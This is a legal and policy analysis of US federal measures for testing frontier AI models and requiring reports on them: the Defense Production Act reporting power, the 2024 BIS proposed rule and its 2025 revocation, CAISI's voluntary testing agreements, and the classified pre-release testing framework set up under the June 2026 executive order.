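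Between September 2025 and December 2026, the statute behind the reporting duty had four different expiry dates and one gap of several weeks. The 2025 lapse did not harm AI reporting, because Trump had already revoked Biden's order. If the duty had still existed, companies could have questioned any report due during the gap. The Act can lapse without anyone deciding to end it, simply because an unrelated budget dispute delays its renewal. Congress has always revived the Act so far, and large majorities voted for the 2026 extension, so permanent expiry seems unlikely. The greater risk for a continuing duty is that it will be interrupted, or that Congress will rewrite the power when it renews the Act.

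### What H.R. 7688 would change

Congress was considering such a rewrite in 2026. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 7688 in February with co-sponsors from both parties, and the House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April. The bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would extend the expiring parts of the Act to September 30, 2031, and renumber section 705 as section 305.

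The bill would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion," from the information power. The president could then demand only what is "necessary" to enforce or administer the Act. Courts sometimes read "necessary" broadly, to mean useful or conducive to a purpose. But judges usually assume that Congress intends to change a law's meaning when it removes words, and these words are the government's best textual argument for the 2023 duty. The bill would also limit the sentence on industry studies to information "essential" to performing them. A request for a model's self-replication test results would be much harder to defend under either standard.

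Other changes in the bill would strengthen the remaining power. The bill would raise the maximum fines for refusing to comply and for breaching confidentiality from $10,000 to $100,000 but keep the maximum prison term at one year. It would bar officials from using the power to collect sensitive personal information, though this would matter little for reports on how models perform. It would also widen the definition of national defense to include public health emergency preparedness and response, which could help a president who wanted information about biological risks from AI.

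The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the interagency committee that coordinates use of the DPA. Members would have to study how new technologies affect activities essential to national defense, and would consider AI when choosing which technologies to cover. The government could cite that task against a developer who argued that information about AI is irrelevant to administering the Act. A future reporting duty might therefore have a clearer purpose, but it would have to meet a stricter test of need.

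Another clause would send every civil lawsuit challenging the use of the Act to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Challengers could no longer choose a court that takes a narrow view of presidential power, such as the Eleventh Circuit, which rejected the vaccine mandate for contractors. They would also get an appellate ruling sooner, because the case would skip the district court.

By mid-August 2026, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment, dated June 16, contains the same changes to section 705 and the same clause on where to sue. If Congress does not enact the language in either form before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

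## The 2024 proposed rule and the 2025 revocation

The Commerce Department first used its reporting power on January 26, 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models. In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation that would have made such reporting a permanent quarterly requirement. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The reporting requirement ended with the order, but some of its other testing measures continued.

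### Who would have reported, and when

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States, but its technical thresholds excluded almost all of them. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-funded technology firms.

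Conducting any training run of more than 10^26 operations triggered the duty, as did acquiring, developing or coming to possess a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second. All or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train. BIS took both figures from Biden's order but raised the minimum networking speed for a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the order covered at a much lower threshold.

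A company that was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months, would have had to email BIS by January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 each year. The April 15 email, for example, would have had to list everything the company planned to do up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them, and BIS could keep sending them back until they were complete. If BIS needed clarification, the company would have seven days to provide it but could ask for more time.

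After reporting once, a company would have had to file with BIS in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that work equally, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Violations would have carried the civil and criminal penalties that already applied to BIS's industrial surveys, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

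### What BIS would have asked about tests

Test results would have come in the answers to BIS's questions, not in the email. The questions had to cover at least four topics. The first three were training, model weights and red-team tests. The fourth was "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or activities or risks of concern to national security. BIS attributed all four to section 4.2(a) of Biden's order, but that section lists only the first three. The fourth topic would have let officials ask about almost anything related to a model's safety.

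Like the order, the rule would not have required any company to run a test, and it would not have set a passing score or delayed a release. BIS also left out the order's reference to NIST guidance. It asked only for performance in "relevant" red-team testing, without saying which tests were relevant or how a company should run them. Companies would have had to work that out from the questions.

The questions might still have led to more testing, because most companies would rather run a test than admit to a national security agency that they hadn't. A company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have had to say so, and probably say so again a few months later.

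The timing of the reports was less well designed. A developer normally announces a training run before it has a model to test, so the first round of answers would contain plans rather than results. BIS said in its introduction to the rule that companies would report later changes every quarter, but the proposed regulation itself required a company with no new training run or cluster only to confirm that it had none. A developer that trained one large model and then spent six months testing it could have argued that it did not have to report the results. This gap would have mattered little for the leading developers, which nearly always have another large run planned.

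### The defense argument for the rule

BIS also explained in the proposal how the reports would serve the DPA, something Biden's order had barely done. It wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve their equipment, and that makers of radar and satellites used it to separate signals from noise. More capable general-purpose models could improve these products further. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building such models, and whether it should stimulate their development.

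BIS then gave a defense reason for each kind of disclosure. Officials needed safety and reliability results because an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people. They needed to know about a company's cybersecurity because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the military relied on. Results on dangerous capabilities would help the government prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used the same models to develop weapons.

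BIS had a good answer to the objection that the reports had nothing to do with administering the DPA. It tied most of the questions to decisions the Act lets the president make, such as whether to finance production. The tie was weakest for the questions about self-replication and influence over events, where BIS said the results would show whether the country needed investment to counteract dangerous capabilities. That reasoning could justify demanding nearly any information about a risky technology.

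BIS was less careful in its public announcement, where it called the information vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". The proposed rule contained no such standards, and the DPA gives no general power to set them for commercial products. A company challenging the rule would have quoted the announcement as evidence that BIS wanted to regulate the industry rather than survey it.

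### What a final rule would have added

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had finalized its 2024 proposed rule, the rule would have bound companies even after Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 in 2025. BIS cited three sources of authority for the rule: the Defense Production Act (DPA), Executive Order 14110, and Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012 to delegate DPA powers to cabinet departments. Trump's revocation would have removed only Executive Order 14110. He could also have withdrawn the 2012 delegation, but the Commerce Department relied on it for its other industrial surveys.

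A later administration that wanted to repeal the rule would have had to propose the repeal, take comments and explain its reasons. The DPA has its own procedure for regulations, which is fairly quick. It requires at least 30 days for public comment and a written response to the comments. BIS allowed the minimum 30 days for comments on its proposed rule, and a repeal could have moved as fast.

Courts enforce these steps only if someone with a concrete injury sues, and few people could have claimed one. The reports were confidential, so the public would not have lost access to any information, and the companies would have welcomed the end of the reporting duty. A poorly justified repeal might therefore have gone unchallenged.

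A final rule would also have exposed the reporting duty to new legal challenges. A developer could have asked a court to decide whether section 705 of the DPA, which authorizes the government to collect information, covers permanent safety reporting. The duty would still have depended on Congress renewing the DPA.

Congress was a more immediate threat to the rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, the Congress that met in January 2025 could disapprove rules that agencies had finalized since about August 2024. BIS did not propose its rule until September, so the new Republican majorities could have disapproved any final version. BIS would then have needed a new law to issue a similar rule. A later president who wants to revive the reporting duty is therefore better off than if BIS had finalized the rule and Congress had disapproved it.

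### How officials can disarm a rule without repealing it

Even without Congress, the new administration could have ignored a final rule. The rule would have required BIS to send companies questions, and companies would have had to report test results only in answer to them. If officials had stopped sending the questions, companies would not have had to report anything. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so a lawsuit to make BIS ask about red-team tests would probably have failed.

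Officials could also have let approval for the AI questions lapse. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring an information request that lacks a valid approval number from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). BIS planned to use the number it already had for its industrial surveys. OMB can approve a request for at most three years at a time, so it could have excluded the AI questions at the next renewal.

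Commerce did much the same to another AI rule. On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, BIS published the "AI diffusion" rule, which tightened export controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of some advanced models. It was an interim final rule, so it had legal force before BIS considered public comments. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it, Commerce announced it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The formal notice would come later, as Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains.

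Ten months later, the notice had still not come. BIS sent a rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, leaving the formal repeal unfinished. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the government's regulatory agenda had described the project as rescinding parts of the diffusion rule and replacing them with something simpler. But Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes the same draft as requiring American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world.

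Commerce could stop enforcing the diffusion rule in a day, but because the rule was final, it could not take it off the books within a year. A future administration could in principle start enforcing whatever remained. A finished AI reporting rule would probably have ended up the same way, unenforced but still on the books, and a later president could have revived it without a new rulemaking.

### What became of the proposal

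The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, about 100 days before the inauguration, and BIS did not publish a final rule in that time. FR Tracker's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a service that follows federal rulemaking, lists no final rule for the proposal. An agency can abandon a proposal without announcing it, and BIS seems to have done so here.

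BIS had reason to hurry, because the Republican Party's July 2024 platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order. It could have started earlier, since Biden had given Commerce 90 days from October 2023 to impose the duty. Commerce chose to meet that deadline with the January 2024 survey, which collected information quickly but created no continuing duty. Almost eight months passed between the survey and the proposed rule.

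### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) is mostly a list of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that Trump revoked. The AI order is 59th, between one on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

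The revocation canceled Biden's instructions to officials but did not undo what officials had already done under them. Trump therefore told the heads of two White House policy councils to review all actions taken under the 78 documents and to have those actions rescinded, replaced or amended "as appropriate". He also gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

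Three days later, Trump ordered a separate review for AI in Executive Order 14179, printed in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said in its introduction that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies", but it contains no revoking clause because Executive Order 14148 had already revoked Biden's AI order. Section 5 directed three White House advisers to examine every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, and to identify any that might hinder a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance".

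Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "consistent with applicable law". If an agency could not finish at once, it had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. If BIS had finalized the reporting rule, companies would have received any available exemptions while BIS worked on the repeal.

Trump set no deadline for the agencies to finish and did not require anyone to publish the results. He gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and he gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

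### Measures that ended at once

The reporting duty was the order's only binding testing requirement for developers, and it was the first to end. After the revocation, Commerce no longer had an instruction to collect the reports, and companies had no standing duty to send them because BIS had not issued a final rule. The thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations disappeared from federal reporting policy at the same time, because BIS had only proposed to write the first into a regulation.

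After the duty ended, the confidentiality provisions of section 705 continued to protect the information that companies had already submitted. The government also kept the power to request more, because Trump revoked neither the 2012 delegation nor BIS's general survey regulations, and BIS went on surveying other industries. A Secretary of Commerce who wanted red-team results could send developers a new survey without a new executive order, although the legal doubts about using the DPA for this purpose would remain.

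### Measures that officials replaced

Biden's order also led to testing rules for the government's own AI. In March 2024, OMB's memorandum M-24-10 required agencies to run tests under realistic conditions before using AI that affected people's rights or safety. A second memorandum, M-24-18, covered buying AI. Both memoranda bound agencies and reached private developers only through the terms of agency purchases.

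These memoranda stayed in force after Trump revoked the order behind them. OMB replaced both in April 2025, about ten days after the 60-day deadline. The new memorandum on agency use, M-25-21, kept a requirement to test before deployment, now for what it called "high-impact" AI. Agencies were already using AI to make decisions about benefits, policing and medical care, and without a testing requirement, they would have had no common standard for checking whether these systems worked.

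A related duty, which requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of the ways they use AI, barely changed. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) bases this duty on the Advancing American AI Act, Biden's order and M-24-10. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) bases it on the same act, along with M-25-21 and an order that Trump signed in 2020. The Trump administration changed the executive documents, but the statute stayed in place and agencies still had to file. The inventories do not cover tests of frontier models, but they show what a developer's reporting duty might have looked like after January 2025 if Congress had written it into law.

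### Measures that survived

The most important body to survive the revocation was the AI Safety Institute, the government's main office for testing frontier models. Commerce announced it in November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it inside NIST. The institute took on much of the order's testing work, but the order had not created it. It belonged to a department with its own budget and statutory task of developing technical standards, so the revocation removed some of the institute's assignments but not its legal basis.

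In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI remained the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models, kept the institute's voluntary testing agreements with developers, and continued to evaluate risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

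The institute probably survived because it was useful to the new administration and put little burden on companies. It could not compel anyone to submit a model, and its staff could measure whether Chinese models were catching up, which mattered to a president who wanted American dominance in AI. Its legal position was still weak because Congress had not established it by statute. Lutnick was therefore able to change its name and mission with an announcement, and another secretary could close it nearly as easily.

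NIST's published guidance survived too. In July 2024 it had issued a profile of generative AI's risks that recommends tests for developers to run. The profile is voluntary, so Trump's advisers had little reason to withdraw it. The AI action plan of July 2025 asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the broader risk framework that the profile accompanies, but not to abandon the framework. The institute's own guide to managing the risk that people misuse powerful models was still a draft when Biden left office.

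Biden's national security memorandum on AI was also not among the 78 documents that Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, though it fell under the national security adviser's 45-day review. Biden had called for the memorandum in his 2023 order and signed it in October 2024. It named the institute as the main government contact for voluntary tests of private models.

The testing measures that lasted had a legal basis outside the order, were voluntary for developers, or both. Only the reporting duty imposed a real obligation on developers, and it depended entirely on the order and a rule that had not been finalized.

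### How long executive orders last

Presidents leave most of their predecessors' executive orders in place. In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), the political scientists James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee counted 4,244 orders from Truman through Obama, of which later presidents had reversed 508, about 12 percent. No new president had reversed more than eight orders in the first 30 days. A change of party made little difference, with 7.8 reversals a year after one and 7.1 otherwise. Pfiffner and Lee suggested that this was because most orders are routine and administrative.

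A later study, *Between Two Fires*, found much more change. Of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, presidents later revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some overlap. The results differ partly because Pfiffner and Lee counted only reversals by successors, while presidents sometimes revoke their own orders. Pfiffner and Lee's totals also cannot include all of the more than 360 orders that President Reagan canceled at once in 1986, because they credit no president with more than 64 reversals.

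Trump's first-term orders fared worse than older ones. By January 2025, presidents had revoked 72 of his 220 orders, or about a third. The share for orders from 1949 to 2013 was similar, at 31 percent, but many of those had been exposed to revocation for decades, while none of Trump's was more than eight years old. Of the 42 orders Biden signed in his first 100 days, 21 were aimed directly at revoking Trump's actions, according to Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024).

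On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked 78 documents, 67 of them executive orders. By Pfiffner and Lee's count, no president from Truman to Obama had reversed that many orders in his entire time in office. The revoked orders included Biden's AI order, which was less than 15 months old.

### What makes revocation more likely

The best-known study of why some orders last is *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017) by Sharece Thrower, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University. It examined revocations between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates how long something lasts and what makes it end sooner. The study tracked each order year by year and included both conditions fixed when the order was issued, such as whether the other party controlled Congress, and conditions that change, such as who is president that year. Thrower found support for the theory that both affect how long an order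 survives.

Lowande and Poznansky later rechecked this work in *Executive Action that Lasts* and extended the data into 2021. They found errors, including 65 orders listed as revoked by the wrong president, but correcting the errors left the results broadly similar. More seriously, most of the estimated effects changed in size or even direction depending on which other variables the researchers included. Reagan's mass revocation also accounted for about 23 percent of all revocations in the original data, and the White House itself described those orders as obsolete or inactive.

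The most robust result was that an order is at greater risk when the sitting president differs politically from the one who issued it. This fits the AI order well. The result seems to conflict with Pfiffner and Lee's finding that a change of party hardly matters, but they compared simple yearly averages and did not account for how many opposing orders each president inherited or what those orders did.

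*Between Two Fires* adds that sitting presidents are less likely to change earlier orders when they face a hostile or united Congress or public disapproval, and that these constraints are strongest for outright revocations. In January 2025 Trump's party controlled both chambers, so he had little reason to expect Congress to retaliate if he revoked an AI order that his party had campaigned against.

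Lowande and Poznansky also found that presidents are less likely to revoke an order that releases, moves or assigns government property or personnel, because canceling the order may not undo the result. A president cannot put oil back in the ground or make declassified documents secret again. The researchers did not include orders that delegate powers or set up task forces in this durable group. Most of Biden's AI order consisted of instructions, deadlines and requests for reports, which a successor can stop by revoking the order.

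The AI Safety Institute was more durable than the reporting duty. By January 2025 it had staff, testing methods and working relationships with developers. If Trump had closed it and later wanted the government to test models, he would have had to rebuild all of these. The reporting duty had produced only one round of survey answers and an unfinished rule.

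## The June 2026 order on voluntary testing before release

After President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, frontier developers had no federal duty to report test results, and the government's testing office worked only with companies that agreed to share their models. Trump kept testing voluntary when he signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Most of the order directs agencies to defend their own computer systems against attackers who use AI. Section 3 directs them to invite developers to share their most capable models before release, but gives no official the power to require it.

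### The threshold and the 30-day window

Three departments lead the work under section 3: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps secure military systems, while CISA protects civilian networks. Trump gave the departments 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to set up a way to measure models and a framework for getting access to them.

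Officials use a classified process to assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", and the NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

Biden's order set its threshold in computing power, which a developer could calculate before training began. The NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do, so a developer cannot be sure that a model qualifies until some version of it exists. Even then the developer may have to ask, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The category also excludes models whose dangers are unrelated to hacking, such as one that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's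 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety toward security against threats such as cyberattacks.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes this decision, not a civilian body such as NIST. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that most of the system is voluntary but that there is "no opting-out of the NSA oversight". This is true only in that a developer cannot stop the NSA from setting a threshold or from testing a product that anyone can buy. Section 3 gives the NSA no right to an unreleased model, and a developer takes on no new duty when its model qualifies as covered.

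Under the access framework, developers can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure.

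In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before developers plan to release a model "to other trusted partners", although news reports and law firms often describe them as coming before public release. A developer that followed the order literally would therefore release a model first to the government, then to partners such as banks or utilities, and finally to the public. Trump set no length for the partners' stage and no minimum for the government's, so a developer that gave the government two days of access would still be within the framework.

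Unlike Biden's reporting duty, Trump's voluntary framework can give officials access to the model itself, so they can run tests the developer never tried. They cannot block a release after a bad result. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

### Why the order cites no statute for testing

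Trump issued the order under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", a stock phrase that names no particular law. Elsewhere in the order he cites statutes that define national security systems and make computer intrusion a crime, but he cites none in Section 3, which covers voluntary testing. That section needs no citation because Trump only told his own subordinates to design tests and invite companies to take part, whereas Biden had compelled companies to report.

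Funding is the weaker point because Trump could not add money himself. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have to build the benchmarking process. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for a related project in the order, a clearinghouse where the government and companies coordinate fixes for software flaws.

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the government's own use of AI for defense and intelligence. It directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff and to ensure the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also tells several of those agencies, including the NSA, to work with industry on securing data centers and AI technology, which could include joint testing. Like the executive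 order, the memorandum binds officials, but a developer that sells to these agencies may still have to show that its models meet their standards, because the agencies can refuse to buy models that don't.

The White House played down its role, saying in a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding that it was not overseeing AI models because such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

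### The draft Trump declined to sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version at a ceremony on May 21, 2026. The White House called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had called the president to raise objections. Some in the industry feared that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice and slow American companies. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

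The draft was already mild. Tech Policy Press observed that Trump had called the order a "blocker" although it would not have required companies to submit anything. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full draft, which contains the same classified benchmarks, NSA role and clause denying any licensing power as the final order. The main change in section 3 cut the period of government access from up to 90 days to up to 30. The final version also added the Secretary of Commerce as an official to consult.

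The shorter window made participation less burdensome but made no legal difference, since a developer could have refused either one. Frazier and Rozenshtein considered 90 days a real burden in a fast-moving market, though a justified one, and questioned whether the government had enough staff to review all the models it would receive. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who had counted six model releases in one three-month span. If developers submitted models at that rate and each review took the full period, officials would have about six models under review at any time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window. The shorter window also leaves less time for difficult tests.

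### The agreements the order builds on

The government had been testing unreleased models for almost two years by June 2026. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each agreement as a memorandum of understanding. The memoranda provided for access to major new models before and after public release, joint research, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements.

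On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models not yet released. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or removed safeguards so that evaluators could see what a model could do when it did not refuse. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

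A memorandum of understanding usually records how the parties intend to cooperate. It becomes an enforceable contract only if they meant to bind themselves and each gave something in return, which a court would decide by looking at the wording. NIST announced the agreements without publishing their texts, and did not state the legal form of the 2026 agreements. Neither announcement mentions a penalty, a minimum number of models, a fixed term or a procedure for leaving. NIST describes the changes that companies make after testing as "voluntary product improvements".

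The government would therefore probably have no grounds to sue if a company stopped sending models, nor would the company if CAISI stopped testing or took too long. Agreements of this kind normally let either side withdraw, often after written notice, and a party could achieve much the same result by no longer cooperating. Confidentiality is better protected, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorization, regardless of the memorandum's terms.

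CAISI can also use a more formal instrument, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST's *Announcement* reports one between the center and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation. Congress created CRADAs in the 1980s to let federal laboratories work with outside partners, and the statute addresses matters such as patents and the confidentiality of results. A CRADA for testing would give developers clearer rights over what the government learns, but they could still decline to sign it.

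The 2024 agreements outlasted the executive order in force when the companies signed them. The Trump administration kept them but renegotiated them to suit its own policy, which shows that such agreements can last but their terms can easily change. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed the web page about the three new agreements without explanation, although CAISI kept testing models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the new order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

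Frazier and Rozenshtein expected the order largely to extend CAISI's existing arrangement, but the order gives CAISI a weaker position than that suggests. The center does not appear in the text, and NIST, its parent agency, is only one of the bodies that the lead departments must consult. Transformer notes that nobody in the government or at the companies is legally obliged to heed CAISI's findings. It puts the center's funding at about $15 million a year, roughly a sixth of what its British counterpart receives. Published documentation for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models lists vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI.

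### What officials had produced by August

On August 3, 2026, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, the White House presented the framework to a larger group of companies but did not publish it. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

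Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people briefed at the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The sources said it did not clearly define the last two terms, though the NSA's classified threshold may supply some of the missing detail. During the 30 days, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part in each review. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems.

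The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. This is a large omission for a program meant to find dangers early, because a developer can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it after release but cannot recall weights that people have already copied. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

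OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the discussions, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft. Attending did not commit a company to submitting models, and the White House announced no agreements afterward. Meta had only recently become involved. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in late June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google had done.

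As of September 10, the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, six companies signed a separate voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The secrecy drew objections from people who otherwise disagree about AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, complained in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Chilson accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw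 none for hiding how the program works. That distinction seems right, because publishing the tests could help a developer train its model to pass them or teach attackers what to look for, while publishing the rules on access and confidentiality would carry neither risk.

### Speed and exposure to lawsuits

The best argument for a voluntary system is that it starts quickly. Trump's officials finished their framework in 60 days, while Biden's Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose a reporting rule. Officials can also revise a voluntary framework whenever models improve, without taking public comments. CAISI's 40 evaluations are the strongest evidence that companies will cooperate without a legal duty. Those evaluations also gave evaluators access to models that section 705 of the Defense Production Act would probably not have reached.

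The framework is also hard to challenge in court, because developers can decline to take part. The NSA's decision to class a model as covered has no legal consequences by itself, so it is probably not a final agency action that a developer could challenge. The major questions doctrine offers little basis for a challenge either, because the government claims no power over anyone.

A more plausible plaintiff would be a cybersecurity company that officials kept off the list of trusted partners while its competitors got early access to a powerful model. Losing business to a favored competitor can be a concrete injury. But the developer also helps choose the partners, and the company would have to identify another law that the officials broke because, under section 5, the order itself creates no enforceable rights.

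Outsiders who want to read the framework have a better chance under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The agencies could withhold trade secrets and some internal deliberations, but the official's remark to Axios would make it harder to argue that the whole document is classified.

A voluntary program is just as easy to end. Trump or a successor could revoke the order in one sentence, with no regulation to repeal. The NSA director can also raise the threshold until hardly any model meets it, and outsiders might never find out. But agencies could keep testing after a revocation, because they signed agreements with developers before Trump issued the order and do not need the order to sign more.

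### When a developer declines

According to the Congressional Research Service, gaps could open if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if reviews are too short. The exclusion of open models suggests that officials were using a narrow definition by August. It is harder to tell whether major developers have declined, because neither the White House nor the companies publish a list of models that the government has tested.

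Companies that take part may learn about flaws before criminals do, sell more easily to the government, and avoid blame if something goes wrong. But the Congressional Research Service notes that they may also face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results, and collecting such details in federal systems gives spies and hackers a new target. A competitor that skips the review can also release its model sooner.

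The system probably works best for companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which need it least because they already have testing staff and relationships with the government. Semafor reported fears in the industry that firms outside the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out, which matters less if their models are less dangerous. Foreign developers are a bigger gap. A Chinese company has little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model, so the government will usually be able to test it only after release.

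The order does not authorize officials to fine or subpoena a developer that refuses testing, or to seek a court order against it. They can ask again, criticize the company publicly, or use another law.

### Whether voluntary testing is the legal limit

Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May that voluntary measures were "the ceiling" of this administration's policy on frontier AI. They were describing the politics after Trump had balked at even a voluntary program. But ten days after he signed the order, the government went beyond voluntary measures and used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Transformer also describes how the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

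A president can legally require some AI testing without waiting for Congress to act. In January 2024, the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report test results, and no court stopped it. The government can also insist on testing the products it buys. In early May 2026, officials were considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The president could apply that plan to federal agencies through purchasing rules. State and local governments buy their own software, so extending the plan to them would require their consent or a power granted by Congress.

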